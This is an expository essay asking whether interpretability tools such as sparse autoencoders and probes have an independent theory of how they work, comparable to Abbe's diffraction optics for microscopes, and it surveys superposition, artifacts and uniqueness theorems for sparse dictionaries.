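# Whether interpretability tools have an independent theory of how the instrument works

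## What a theory of an instrument is

Interpretability research tries to find out how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose how the network trains, but they do not write the steps the trained network follows. Those steps depend on a very long list of learned numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers have built tools that turn the numbers into something readable. Such a tool might list the concepts active while a language model processes a sentence, or score how much each word contributed to the answer.

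A theory of an instrument explains why a tool's output corresponds to structure in the object being examined, and specifies when it does not. For a light microscope, this theory comes from optics, above all from Ernst Abbe's account of how a lens forms an image of fine detail. If an interpretability tool indicates that a network contains a feature for the French language, a theory of the tool would explain why that indication should be right. Such a theory normally includes a forward model, which is a rule for working out what output the tool would give for an object of known structure. It should also predict artifacts, which are patterns in the output that come from the tool or the preparation rather than the specimen.

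How far the tools of interpretability have such a theory is unsettled, and even stating the question takes some vocabulary.

### Features, directions and superposition

At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input (roughly each word, in a language model). The activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a cat" or "is in French", that researchers suppose the network represents in its activations.

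The simplest hope was that each neuron, a single entry in the list, would track one feature. Some do. But Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In large language models, neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers therefore look for features in directions, which can run across many neurons at once. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, then

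activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of their strengths. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all do, and cites work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

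Superposition is the representation of more features than the activation has dimensions. A small example shows how this is possible and what it costs. Take an activation with only two numbers, and three features: cat, car and tree. Three mutually perpendicular directions do not fit in a plane, so spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

An image with a cat at strength 1 gives the activation (1, 0). We read off a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. The cat reading is 1, which is correct, but the car and tree readings are −0.5 each, although neither is in the image. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm here, because a step that sets negative numbers to zero removes it. If the image has both a cat and a car at strength 1, the activation is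 (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and −1 for tree. The cat and car readings are now half what they should be. The scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

Tiny networks, at least, learn arrangements like this one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, for the same kind of model, that some overlap is unavoidable once the represented features outnumber the dimensions. Large networks have much more room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions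 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

Interpretability tools have to work through the example in reverse, inferring the features from the activation (0.5, 0.87). One answer is cat 1, car 1. Another is cat 2, car 2, tree 1, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. A third is a single feature, "cat next to car", with its own direction (0.5, 0.87) and strength 1. All three reproduce the activation exactly. Assuming sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time, favours the first answer over the second. But it favours the third over the first, which is the true one, because the third needs only one active feature. More images would help if cats and cars mostly appear apart, but much less if they usually appear together.

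The investigator lacks identifiability, the property that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to trivial relabelling. The target is also vague. Elhage and colleagues thought of cat and car as features and of "cat plus car" as a mixture, but they had no definition of "feature" they were confident in. They considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the last and admitted that it is slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out a further ambiguity, since researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input (the content of a representation) and for the neuron or direction that carries it (the vehicle). A theory of the instrument has to connect the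 two, so it needs a separate term for each.

### Three families of tools

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. The standard way to obtain one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few dictionary entries. Each learned entry is called a latent. It has a direction and an activation on each input, and it may or may not match a feature. The fraction of variance unexplained is the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt version misses.

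To build a probe, researchers label inputs, for example by whether they are in French, collect the network's activations on all of them, and fit a simple classifier or regression that predicts the label from the activation. If the probe is linear, the fit also yields a direction in activation space.

Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the words or pixels of the input, or among internal components. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with a small change to each part. Others delete or replace parts and record how the output changes.

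### Knowing the arithmetic and knowing why it works

Anyone can inspect how these tools compute their output. An SAE, for example, is a short program with known weights, so anyone can repeat each multiplication and get the same result. But knowing the computation does not by itself amount to a theory of the instrument, just as having a full blueprint of a microscope would not.

Knowing exactly how a tool computes its output is not enough for a theory of the instrument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know a network's weights and architecture completely, can measure any activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the network. They have to posit features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. The same problem applies to a tool attached to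 the network. Knowing every step from activation to latent tells researchers the latent's numerical value, but not whether anything in the network corresponds to it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis identified brain regions predictive of the emotions shown. The paper describes a similar control experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random so that it has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, components of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. A standard statistical correction for testing many hypotheses at once should eliminate the correlations.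 The probe's result is more instructive, because a random network still passes along information about which words went in, and a classifier can use that information. The probe's arithmetic was correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had a mechanism for judging sentiment.

The missing piece is an argument from assumptions about the network, through the tool's procedure, to a conclusion about what the output corresponds to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how far ordinary practice falls short of this. Users of SAEs often want to claim that the learned latents correspond to a unique set of concepts, but they have only found a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training activations with small error, and other sets might do equally well. This is a problem of identifiability. Users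 of probes want to claim that the model represents refusal at some layer, but their evidence shows only that refusal can be predicted from the activations there. They have measured one quantity and made a claim about another, and more data of the same kind will not fix that.

Because the tools are software, it is easy to work out part of a theory, the forward model, which describes what the instrument returns for a known object. For an SAE, one can build synthetic activations from chosen features and run the SAE on them. This shows what the SAE returns in each case tested but does not give a general rule. Its relevance also depends on whether the synthetic activations resemble those of a real network, which is in doubt.

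Researchers are fairly candid about this. Sharkey and colleagues state in a section heading of their review that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations, and they leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, lists the conditions under which an SAE's dictionary is identifiable as an open question, and adds that no general theorem shows that recovered features are a model's unique and complete set of internal concepts. Whether users need such a theory before they trust a tool is a separate dispute. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought microscopists had mostly managed without one.

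### Two senses of "independent"

A theory of the instrument gives little support if it depends on what it is meant to support. Philosophers of science have long worried about this kind of circularity in observation generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* notes that the models scientists use to make and interpret observations add content from human concepts to what comes from the object itself. According to Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, a background theory may shape an observation without circularity, provided the observation is not meant to test that theory.

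In this first sense, a theory of the instrument is independent if it does not presuppose the particular claim under test. SAEs meet this standard reasonably well for everyday claims. Someone who uses an SAE to ask whether a model has a feature for French assumes that activations are sums of directions and that few features are active at once. Neither assumption is about French, and the search might not find such a feature. But if the same person uses the latents as evidence that features are linear, the method already assumes the claim, since an SAE returns directions whatever it is trained on. Very poor reconstruction would count against linearity, but a tidy-looking dictionary does little to confirm it.

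The second sense requires the theory to have some support besides the tool's own outputs. Optics easily meets this requirement, since anyone can check the laws of refraction with a prism and a lamp, without using a microscope. The linear representation hypothesis is a harder case. Sharkey and colleagues list three supports for its weak version: the success of linear probes, the success of steering, and the success of SAEs in finding seemingly interpretable latents. If the hypothesis is used as a theory of the SAE, the last of these is the tool's own output. Linear probes are a separate tool, but they too can find only directions. Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations during a run and observing how its behaviour changes. It provides the best support of the three because the SAE did not generate that behaviour, although the direction itself often comes from a probe or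 an SAE.

Toy models provide independent support for a theory of the instrument. Elhage and colleagues chose the input features themselves and could read the feature directions directly from the weights. This gave them ground truth, meaning they knew what was in the network without relying on the tool being tested. However, a five-feature network is much simpler than a language model, so the findings may not carry over.

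A study can have independence in Kosso's sense without the other kind. A study of French latents may presuppose nothing about French and still depend on a theory whose only support is earlier studies of latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such a loop. The choice of dataset biases the dictionary, people read too much into the latents when they label them and accept strong claims after weak validation, and those claims then guide the choice of the next dataset.

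### The microscope comparison

Interpretability researchers have compared their own tools to microscopes, though not always to make the same point. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, used the comparison to argue about what science should study. Microscopes let people see cells, which led to a new discipline with its own objects of study rather than a more detailed zoology. They proposed that single neurons and weights likewise deserve thousands of hours of investigation. They also used the comparison to defend qualitative research. By their account, microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, his book of drawings, and the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result. OpenAI also released a public collection of neuron visualizations called Microscope, which initially covered nine vision models.

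Olah and colleagues argued case by case that their visualizations were accurate, not from a general theory of how the method works. For neurons that seemed to detect curves, they gave seven lines of evidence, including images optimized to excite the neuron, responses to synthetic curves at different angles, and a replacement circuit with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original. This evidence strongly supports a claim about curve detectors, but it does not automatically transfer to other neurons, let alone to a tool that must learn a dictionary of features before anyone can examine them.

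Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) is closer to a comparison between instruments. It describes an attempt, inspired by neuroscience, to build "a kind of AI microscope" that identifies patterns of activity and flows of information. In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found the concept "rabbit" active before the second line began, although they had expected no planning ahead. The line ended in "habit" when they suppressed that concept, and in "green" when they injected "green".

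Anthropic cautions that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms it displays may be artifacts of the tools. Interventions like the one on "rabbit" offer some protection against this, but each checks only one finding. By the standard that Joshi and colleagues propose, a successful intervention justifies the claim that changing this part changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the part is the mechanism. It also doesn't show how often the method produces artifacts, or on which kinds of network and prompt to expect them.

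## How optics explains a microscope image

Until the 1870s, lens makers worked mostly by trial and error. Carl Zeiss, who ran an instrument workshop in Jena, wanted to design his lenses by calculation, and in 1866 he recruited Ernst Abbe, a young lecturer at the university there. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ernst Abbe* (2008), the first objectives designed this way (the lenses nearest the specimen) brought rays together far better than the old ones, but their images were duller and showed less detail. The old objectives accepted a wider cone of light, and geometrical optics, which treats light as rays, could not explain why this mattered so much. Abbe found the explanation in the wave nature of light and published it in 1873.

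### From grating to image

Abbe's analysis starts with a very simple specimen, a grating of narrow clear slits separated by opaque bars. Suppose light of a single wavelength λ shines straight through it. Each slit acts as a source of new waves, which spread out in all directions. In most directions the waves from different slits cancel. They reinforce each other only where the path from each slit is longer than the path from its neighbour by a whole number of wavelengths. If the slits are a distance d apart, that extra path is d sin θ for light leaving at an angle θ, so the strong beams satisfy

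d sin θ = mλ, with m = 0, ±1, ±2, …

Each value of m labels one diffraction order. The zeroth order goes straight on, and the others leave in pairs on either side of it. A finer grating spreads the orders to wider angles. For green light of 550 nanometres (nm) and slits 2000 nm apart, the first three orders leave at about 16, 33 and 56 degrees. There is no fourth order because the sine of its angle would have to exceed 1. For slits 1000 nm apart, the first order leaves at about 33 degrees and there is no second.

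The objective collects only the beams that fall inside its cone. If the cone extends 40 degrees from the axis, it takes in the first and second orders of the coarser grating but misses the third. The collected beams focus to a row of spots in a plane behind the lens, the back focal plane. Beyond it they spread out again, overlap and interfere, and this interference pattern is the image. Each pair of orders contributes one ripple. Measuring position x on the scale of the specimen, from the middle of a slit, the light wave in the image is

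a₀ + 2a₁ cos(2πx/d) + 2a₂ cos(4πx/d) + …

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the orders. The brightness is the square of this sum. Any order that misses the lens drops out.

If only the zeroth order gets through, the sum is constant and the image has no lines. Lummer and Reiche (2023), in *Ernst Abbe's theory of image formation in the microscope*, a translation of a book they compiled in 1910, calculate that adding only the first orders gives the right number of lines, but the bright and dark bands are equally wide and fade gradually into each other. Reproducing the sharp edges and correct widths requires the higher orders.

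The resolution limit follows from asking when the first order just gets in. Microscopists describe the cone by its numerical aperture, NA = n sin α, where α is the angle from the axis to the edge of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between specimen and lens (1 for air, about 1.5 for oil). Inside that medium the wavelength shrinks to λ/n, so the first order leaves at an angle for which n sin θ = λ/d. It enters the lens only if λ/d is no larger than NA. With straight illumination, the finest grating that still shows lines therefore has the spacing

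d = λ / NA.

Tilting the illumination improves on this. DoITPoMS, a set of teaching pages on materials science, gives the short derivation. If the light arrives at an angle i, the zeroth order enters the lens on one side of the axis and one of the first orders on the other, and the two are related by d(n sin i + n sin θ) = λ. Neither n sin i nor n sin θ can exceed NA, so the limit becomes

d = λ / (2 NA).

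The other first order is lost, but one first order and the zeroth are enough to produce a ripple with the right spacing. *What is a microscope?* (Peckham, 2024) gives an NA of 1.4 for today's oil-immersion lenses. At that NA, the limits for 550 nm light are about 393 nm with straight illumination and 196 nm with oblique.

Peckham points out that the 1873 paper set out the principles but not the famous formula, which Abbe published in 1882. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz reached the same limit independently. In *On the Limits of the Optical Capacity of the Microscope* (1874), he argued that blurring by diffraction must grow with magnification, however the instrument is built. In *The Relation of Aperture and Power in the Microscope* (1882), Abbe called magnification beyond what the aperture can supply "empty amplification".

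A microscope can show that a grating has lines at spacings far too small for it to show what the lines look like. Lummer and Reiche calculate when an image is truly similar to the grating, assuming that diffraction orders up to the tenth are strong enough to matter. With 350 nm ultraviolet light and the largest aperture they thought possible, the spacing must be at least about 2100 nm, ten times the spacing at which lines first appear under straight illumination. Between those two spacings, the microscope shows lines that really exist but gives them the wrong profile.

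### Lines that are not in the specimen

We can test the sum over orders by blocking the first orders and letting only the zeroth and second through. The sum is then a₀ + 2a₂ cos(4πx/d), which repeats every d/2 instead of every d, so the image should have twice as many lines as the grating.

Davidson, in *Pioneers in Optics* (2009), describes a kit that Abbe proposed in 1876 to show how diffraction orders form the image, and that the Zeiss company sold for many years. It had a slide of gratings, a low-power objective, and a set of small masks to insert at the back focal plane, where the orders appear as separate spots. One mask had three slits that passed only the central beam and the second orders. With this mask in place, the observer sees lines at half their true spacing. Physicists now usually call this the Abbe–Porter experiment.

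The same arithmetic covers other masks. If a mask blocks the central beam and passes only the two first orders, the wave is 2a₁ cos(2πx/d), and squaring it also gives two bright lines for every real one. If the slits and bars of the grating are equally wide, the second orders have zero strength, so the three-slit mask should leave a blank field instead of doubled lines. Masks can also remove real structure. In the Université Grenoble Alpes photographs in *Fourier optics*, the object is a vertical grating laid over a horizontal one. A vertical slit in the diffraction plane passes only the beams from the horizontal lines, so the vertical lines vanish from the image.

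The false image is strong evidence for Abbe's theory because it is so specific. A vaguer theory, that lenses just make things look bigger, gives no reason to expect exactly twice as many lines. The result also shows that inspecting an image can miss errors. The doubled lines look like a good picture of a finer grating, and an observer who did not know about the mask would have no reason to doubt them.

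### From gratings to any specimen

Abbe tested his theory on gratings, which few biologists study, and some microscopists held this against him. Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes* (1983), quotes the 1916 edition of a standard American textbook, which conceded that the experiments were striking but objected that ordinary use of the microscope never involves such conditions. The objection is reasonable for any theory tested on simple cases, and interpretability researchers face a version of it when they draw conclusions about large networks from toy ones.

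Abbe's result for one grating extends to any specimen, whether a muscle fibre or a speck of dust, without further assumptions about what the specimen is. The mathematician Joseph Fourier showed that any pattern, however irregular, is a sum of smooth waves of different spacings, so a specimen is equivalent to many gratings laid on top of each other. Because light waves add, the lens treats each grating as it would treat that grating alone. The theory also predicts how the lens distorts the image of a sharp edge. An edge contains waves of every spacing, and the lens cuts off the finest. In *The Optics of Microscope Image Formation*, Wolf (2007) adds up the waves for a pattern of black and white bands and shows that even with twelve waves, the finest of them 23 times finer than the first, the sum still oscillates near each edge. Microscopists see this ringing as faint extra lines alongside real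 boundaries.

Another description of the same physics starts from points instead of gratings. A perfect lens does not image a point of light as a point. It produces a small bright disc surrounded by faint rings, the Airy disk, whose first ring has only about 2% of the central brightness. The general name for the image of a point is the point spread function. Any object is a collection of points, so, as Wolf remarks, whoever knows how the microscope treats one point knows how it treats everything. For objects that give off their own light, such as fluorescent dyes, the brightnesses simply add:

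image at x = sum over all points y of (brightness of the object at y) × (spread function at x − y).

The image is the object blurred by the spread function. Under the Rayleigh criterion, a common rule of thumb, two points can be told apart if they are at least 0.61 λ/NA apart, which is 240 nm in the example above. Wolf stresses that this figure depends on how small a dip in brightness the human eye can notice, and that digital cameras can do somewhat better. A better camera cannot get past the cutoff in Abbe's theory, because the light carrying finer detail never enters the lens.

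Suppose a microscope's blur leaves half of each point's light in place and sends a quarter to the position on either side. A single point of brightness 4 becomes 1, 2, 1. In a long row of points with alternating brightnesses 4, 0, 4, 0, each bright position keeps 2 and receives nothing, while each dark position receives 1 from each side, so the image is 2, 2, 2, 2. A uniform row of brightness 2 gives the same image, so no computation can recover the stripes from the image alone.

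This is a failure of identifiability, as in the cat and car example, where several sets of features gave the same activation. The microscopist has one advantage, which is knowing in advance which questions cannot be answered from the image, because the spread function determines that specimens give the same image when they differ only in detail beyond the cutoff.

### Errors with a known shape

Real lenses also fall short of the diffraction limit in regular ways. Two of the most important errors are spherical and chromatic aberration.

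Spherical aberration comes from the shape of the glass. Hacking explains that polishing by random rubbing produces a spherical surface. Such a surface brings rays to a single focus only when the angles are small enough that their sines are practically equal to the angles themselves. The sine is 0.5% smaller than the angle at 10 degrees and 8% smaller at 40 degrees. Rays through the outer part of the lens therefore focus at a different distance from rays near the axis, which blurs a point into a smear that gets worse as the aperture widens. Chromatic aberration occurs because glass bends different colours by different amounts. Red and blue light from one point focus at different distances, so a sharp image in one colour overlaps a blurred image in the other.

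Opticians can design against an error if they know its form. A convex lens of crown glass combined with a concave lens of flint glass brings two chosen colours to the same focus, and opticians can calculate the colour error that remains. Abbe derived a further requirement for the spherical error, called the sine condition, which ensures that every zone of the lens magnifies by the same amount. He examined several objectives that craftsmen had made by trial and error and found that all of them met this condition, so the theory also explained why the old method had worked.

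Abbe could also say how much a given fault in the preparation would affect the image. A specimen usually sits under a thin cover glass, which bends the light before it reaches the lens. His 1882 paper reports that an objective accepting a cone of light only a few degrees wide can focus on the bottom of a trough of water with no loss. At 60 degrees, a cover glass 0.1 mm thicker or thinner than standard visibly blurs the image. Above 100 degrees, with air between the specimen and the lens, a difference of 0.02 mm is enough to blur it.

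Poor focus can swap light and dark in parts of a microscope image, as well as blur it. *Periodic Diffraction Images*, a teaching page by the microscope maker Olympus, shows this with a test star, a target of black and white wedges that narrow towards the centre. As the image goes out of focus, the black and white lines in some zones change places but remain visible. The amount of defocus determines which spacings reverse, so a microscopist can work out where to expect the reversal.

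### When the microscope itself assumes sparsity

For most of the twentieth century, Abbe's limit seemed final for light microscopes. Several newer methods get around it, and one of them, single-molecule localisation microscopy, resembles a sparse dictionary closely enough to examine in detail. According to Peckham, one ingredient of an early version called PALM is a fluorescent protein that stays dark until a pulse of light switches it on.

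The experimenter attaches such molecules to the structure of interest and switches on a few of them at random. Each appears as a blurred spot more than 200 nm wide. If a spot comes from a single molecule, the molecule must be at its centre, which software can locate with an error much smaller than the spot's width. In the ideal case the error is the spread of the spot divided by the square root of the number of photons collected, so a spread of 100 nm and 400 photons give an error of 5 nm. The experimenter lets these molecules fade, switches on a few others, repeats this thousands of times and plots all the centres together.

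All this depends on the lit molecules being far enough apart that their spots do not overlap. If two molecules 150 nm apart light up together, their spots merge, and software that assigns one molecule to each spot reports a single position somewhere between them, where there may be nothing. As a result, two parallel fibres can appear to be joined by a false bridge of points, or appear as a single fibre. Crowded regions can also look thinner and sharper than they are, which is a problem because users hope to see sharp images.

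A sparse autoencoder can make a similar mistake by replacing "cat" and "car" with a single latent for "cat next to car". In both cases, the method produces a simpler but wrong answer, with one source instead of two. But the microscopist knows the shape of a single molecule's spot beforehand, from optics and from measurements on isolated molecules, whereas an autoencoder has to learn its directions from the same mixtures it is meant to separate. The microscopist can also weaken the switching pulse so that fewer molecules glow at once, then check whether the same structure appears. Researchers can choose which sentences to give a language model, but they have no comparable control over how many features it uses on each.

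### Five things to ask of a theory

Optics supplies five things that one can look for in a theory of any other instrument:

1. A forward model, which gives the expected image for any specimen one cares to specify, including specimens nobody has tried.
2. A limit of resolution, beyond which different specimens produce the same image.
3. The form of the error, meaning how the image departs from the specimen and how this changes with the settings.
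4. Predicted artifacts, with the conditions under which they appear.
5. Independence from what the specimen is.

The first matters most in optics, because the next three can be calculated from it. This need not be true elsewhere. For example, an SAE automatically provides a case-by-case forward model, but that model alone does not give a limit of resolution.

Independence makes the other four useful on an unfamiliar specimen. The theory does need some facts about the specimen, such as its thickness and refractive index, but the microscopist can usually find these out without knowing what the structure under study looks like, so the reasoning isn't circular. Abbe slightly overstated the theory's reach in 1882 when he insisted that, because the physical conditions are always the same, his principle held for "objects of every kind, regular or irregular". He acknowledged that thick specimens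 look hazy under wide apertures, since light from other depths overlays the plane in focus. Peckham mentions a lens of NA 1.63 that Abbe and Zeiss made in 1889, which formed a proper image only if the specimen had a refractive index of at least 1.6.

### What optics does not cover

Optics explains how the image relates to the specimen on the slide, but not how that specimen relates to the living cell, and biologists often worry more about the second. Most living material is transparent, so an ordinary microscope shows little of it without a stain. Hacking notes that most aniline dyes, which made much of nineteenth-century microbiology possible, are strong poisons. A biologist using them is looking at a dead and quite possibly damaged cell. Some of the visible structure may result from the damage, and even a perfect lens would still show it. With electron microscopes, biologists similarly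 disputed whether mesosomes, apparent folds in bacterial membranes, were just a product of the preparation.

Staining also changes what the image shows. Hacking quotes a textbook by the microscopist E. M. Slayter, who describes an image as a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation used. In a stained cell, this is largely a map of where the dye went. A biologist needs chemistry to know what the dye binds to, and therefore which substance in the cell the image maps. Optics doesn't identify the structures a microscope resolves, either. Biologists believed much of what they saw before Abbe explained how the instrument worked. After he did, they still had to find out by other means what a dark spot was and whether it had been there when the cell was alive.

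## What can be proved about sparse dictionaries

Long before anyone trained a sparse dictionary on a language model, engineers used them to process signals and neuroscientists used them to model how the brain encodes sensory input. Mathematicians proved uniqueness theorems, which state when a sparse description of the data is the only one possible. These theorems are the closest thing SAEs have to Abbe's theory, but several of their premises fail for real SAEs or concern facts about the network that nobody can observe.

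### The algorithm and its forward model

An SAE processes an activation a in three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and multiplies by a learned matrix W, which gives every latent a score: p = W(a − b).
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The result is the code z, which lists how active each latent is.
3. The decoder adds up the dictionary entries, each scaled by its latent's activation, and restores the offset: â = Dz + b. The columns of D are the dictionary entries.

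Training adjusts W, D and b to make the squared error |a − â|² small on average. SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty.** Negative scores become zero. Training also adds λ times the sum of the code to the loss, which pushes small scores to zero as well.
- **TopK.** The k highest scores stay as they are, and the rest become zero.
- **JumpReLU.** A score stays if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise becomes zero. Training penalises the number of active latents, using a smoothed version of the count.

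For scores of 3, 2, 0.4 and −1, ReLU returns 3, 2, 0.4 and 0. TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both return 3, 2, 0 and 0.

The L1 penalty causes an error of known form. Suppose an activation has strength s along a single dictionary entry, and the latent has value z. The training loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2, so the latent underestimates the strength by λ/2 however strong the feature is. Designers also have to fix the length of the dictionary entries, usually at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the entries longer and the latent values smaller.

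The forward model for sparse dictionaries combines the linear representation hypothesis with sparsity. An activation a equals Dz, where D is the dictionary and z is a code with few non-zero entries. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) state the usual premises in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*: the equation holds exactly, every direction has length 1, strengths are never negative, and each feature is absent from at least a fraction S of inputs. Finding the code when the dictionary is known is called sparse coding. An SAE has to find both, which is harder.

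### When the dictionary is known

Suppose an investigator already has the true dictionary and wants the code for one activation. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 when only one sufficiently sparse code exists. Let μ be the largest overlap between two different entries, meaning the absolute value of their dot product. If a code has k active entries and

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2,

then no other code with k or fewer active entries gives the same activation.

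To prove this, suppose two different codes, each with at most k active entries, gave the same activation. Their difference is then a combination of at most 2k entries that adds up to zero. Rescale it so that its largest strength is 1. The other entries, at most 2k − 1 of them, must cancel the entry with that strength, and each can contribute at most μ along that entry's direction. So (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1, which contradicts the condition.

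For cat, car and tree, spaced 120 degrees apart, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only images with one feature. It doesn't extend to two features because the theorem allows negative strengths. Cat and car, each at strength 1, add up to (0.5, 0.87), and tree at strength −1 gives the same point. If strengths cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, this ambiguity disappears, and the example does better than the theorem's worst-case guarantee.

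How far could the guarantee stretch for a large SAE? Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on 4,096-dimensional activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. So many directions cannot all be nearly perpendicular. The Welch bound, a standard result in signal processing, gives the smallest possible μ for K unit vectors in n dimensions:

μ ≥ √((K − n) / (n(K − 1))).

Here that is about 0.0154, so even a perfectly spread dictionary would have the guarantee only up to 33 active entries. An SAE of this size with 128 active entries would have almost four times that many. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions with 40 active, for which the same calculation gives a limit of 15.

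Trained dictionaries are also not perfectly spread. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SAEs with non-negative codes often learn pairs of nearly opposite entries, one for each end of a scale. Such a pair puts μ close to 1, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active entry. The theorem therefore cannot rule out that codes with more active entries are ambiguous, though this does not show that they are.

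A more generous theory replaces pairwise overlap with the restricted isometry property, which requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|².

If the restricted isometry property holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2k active entries, two different k-sparse codes cannot produce the same activation, so the code is unique. SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, and the property also covers that case. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct the activation to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

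Random dictionaries satisfy the property, with high probability, for k up to some constant times n / log(K/n). The constant in the proofs is small, but this limit on k grows almost in proportion to n, while the pairwise guarantee grows only with the square root of n. But SAE dictionaries aren't random, and checking whether one satisfies the property would mean examining every possible set of entries. There are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 entries from 4,096.

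Average-case results require only that most sets of entries be well conditioned, so they allow far more active entries than worst-case results do. They typically assume that the active set is drawn at random, which is doubtful for language. A feature for French and a feature for accented letters, for example, will occur together far more often than by chance. If such sets are badly conditioned, it does not help that most other sets are well conditioned.

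### When the dictionary must be learned

Data can determine an unknown dictionary because of the geometry of sparse activations. If every activation combines two entries, the activations lie on flat planes, one for each pair of entries that occurs together. For example, the plane for cat and car and the plane for cat and tree both contain the cat direction. If every set of four entries is linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), two planes share a line only when their pairs share an entry. The investigator can therefore find the planes and then recover the dictionary from their intersections.

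Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2015) turned this idea into a theorem. If every set of 2k dictionary entries is linearly independent, a rich enough collection of k-sparse examples determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Their argument uses several examples of every set of k entries. For 131,072 entries taken 33 at a time, there are about 10¹³² such sets, so no corpus could supply the examples. Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright (2012) needed far fewer examples, on the order of n log n for n dimensions, but they assumed a dictionary with only as many entries as dimensions. That assumption rules out superposition, which is the reason people train SAEs.

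Nelson and colleagues look for conditions that someone could test on a trained SAE. They count an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign. This is a weaker requirement than finding the network's true features, but they call it a "bare minimum", since two conflicting accounts of a network cannot both be right.

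The first proof shows that a stable dictionary is not enough, because two SAEs with identical dictionaries could still disagree completely about which latents are on. The construction includes four entries in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two entries at strength 1, and also the sum of the last two at strength of about 0.75. Each description has two active entries and, apart from rounding, no error. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

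Nelson and colleagues' positive result relaxes restricted isometry by requiring it only for the sets of entries that the SAE uses across pairs of inputs. Suppose two SAEs both satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every activation with small error, any two entries sometimes appear separately, and the strengths within each active set vary in every direction. Then the two dictionaries and their codes nearly match, and the mismatch disappears as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Nelson and colleagues point out that this guarantees neither recovery of the true features nor stability on other data. They had to repair the theorem after acceptance because, while translating the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak.

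### What a one-step encoder cannot compute

These theorems concern the best possible code for an activation. An SAE applies the same quick calculation to every activation instead of searching for that code, an approach called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss compared with an optimal code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

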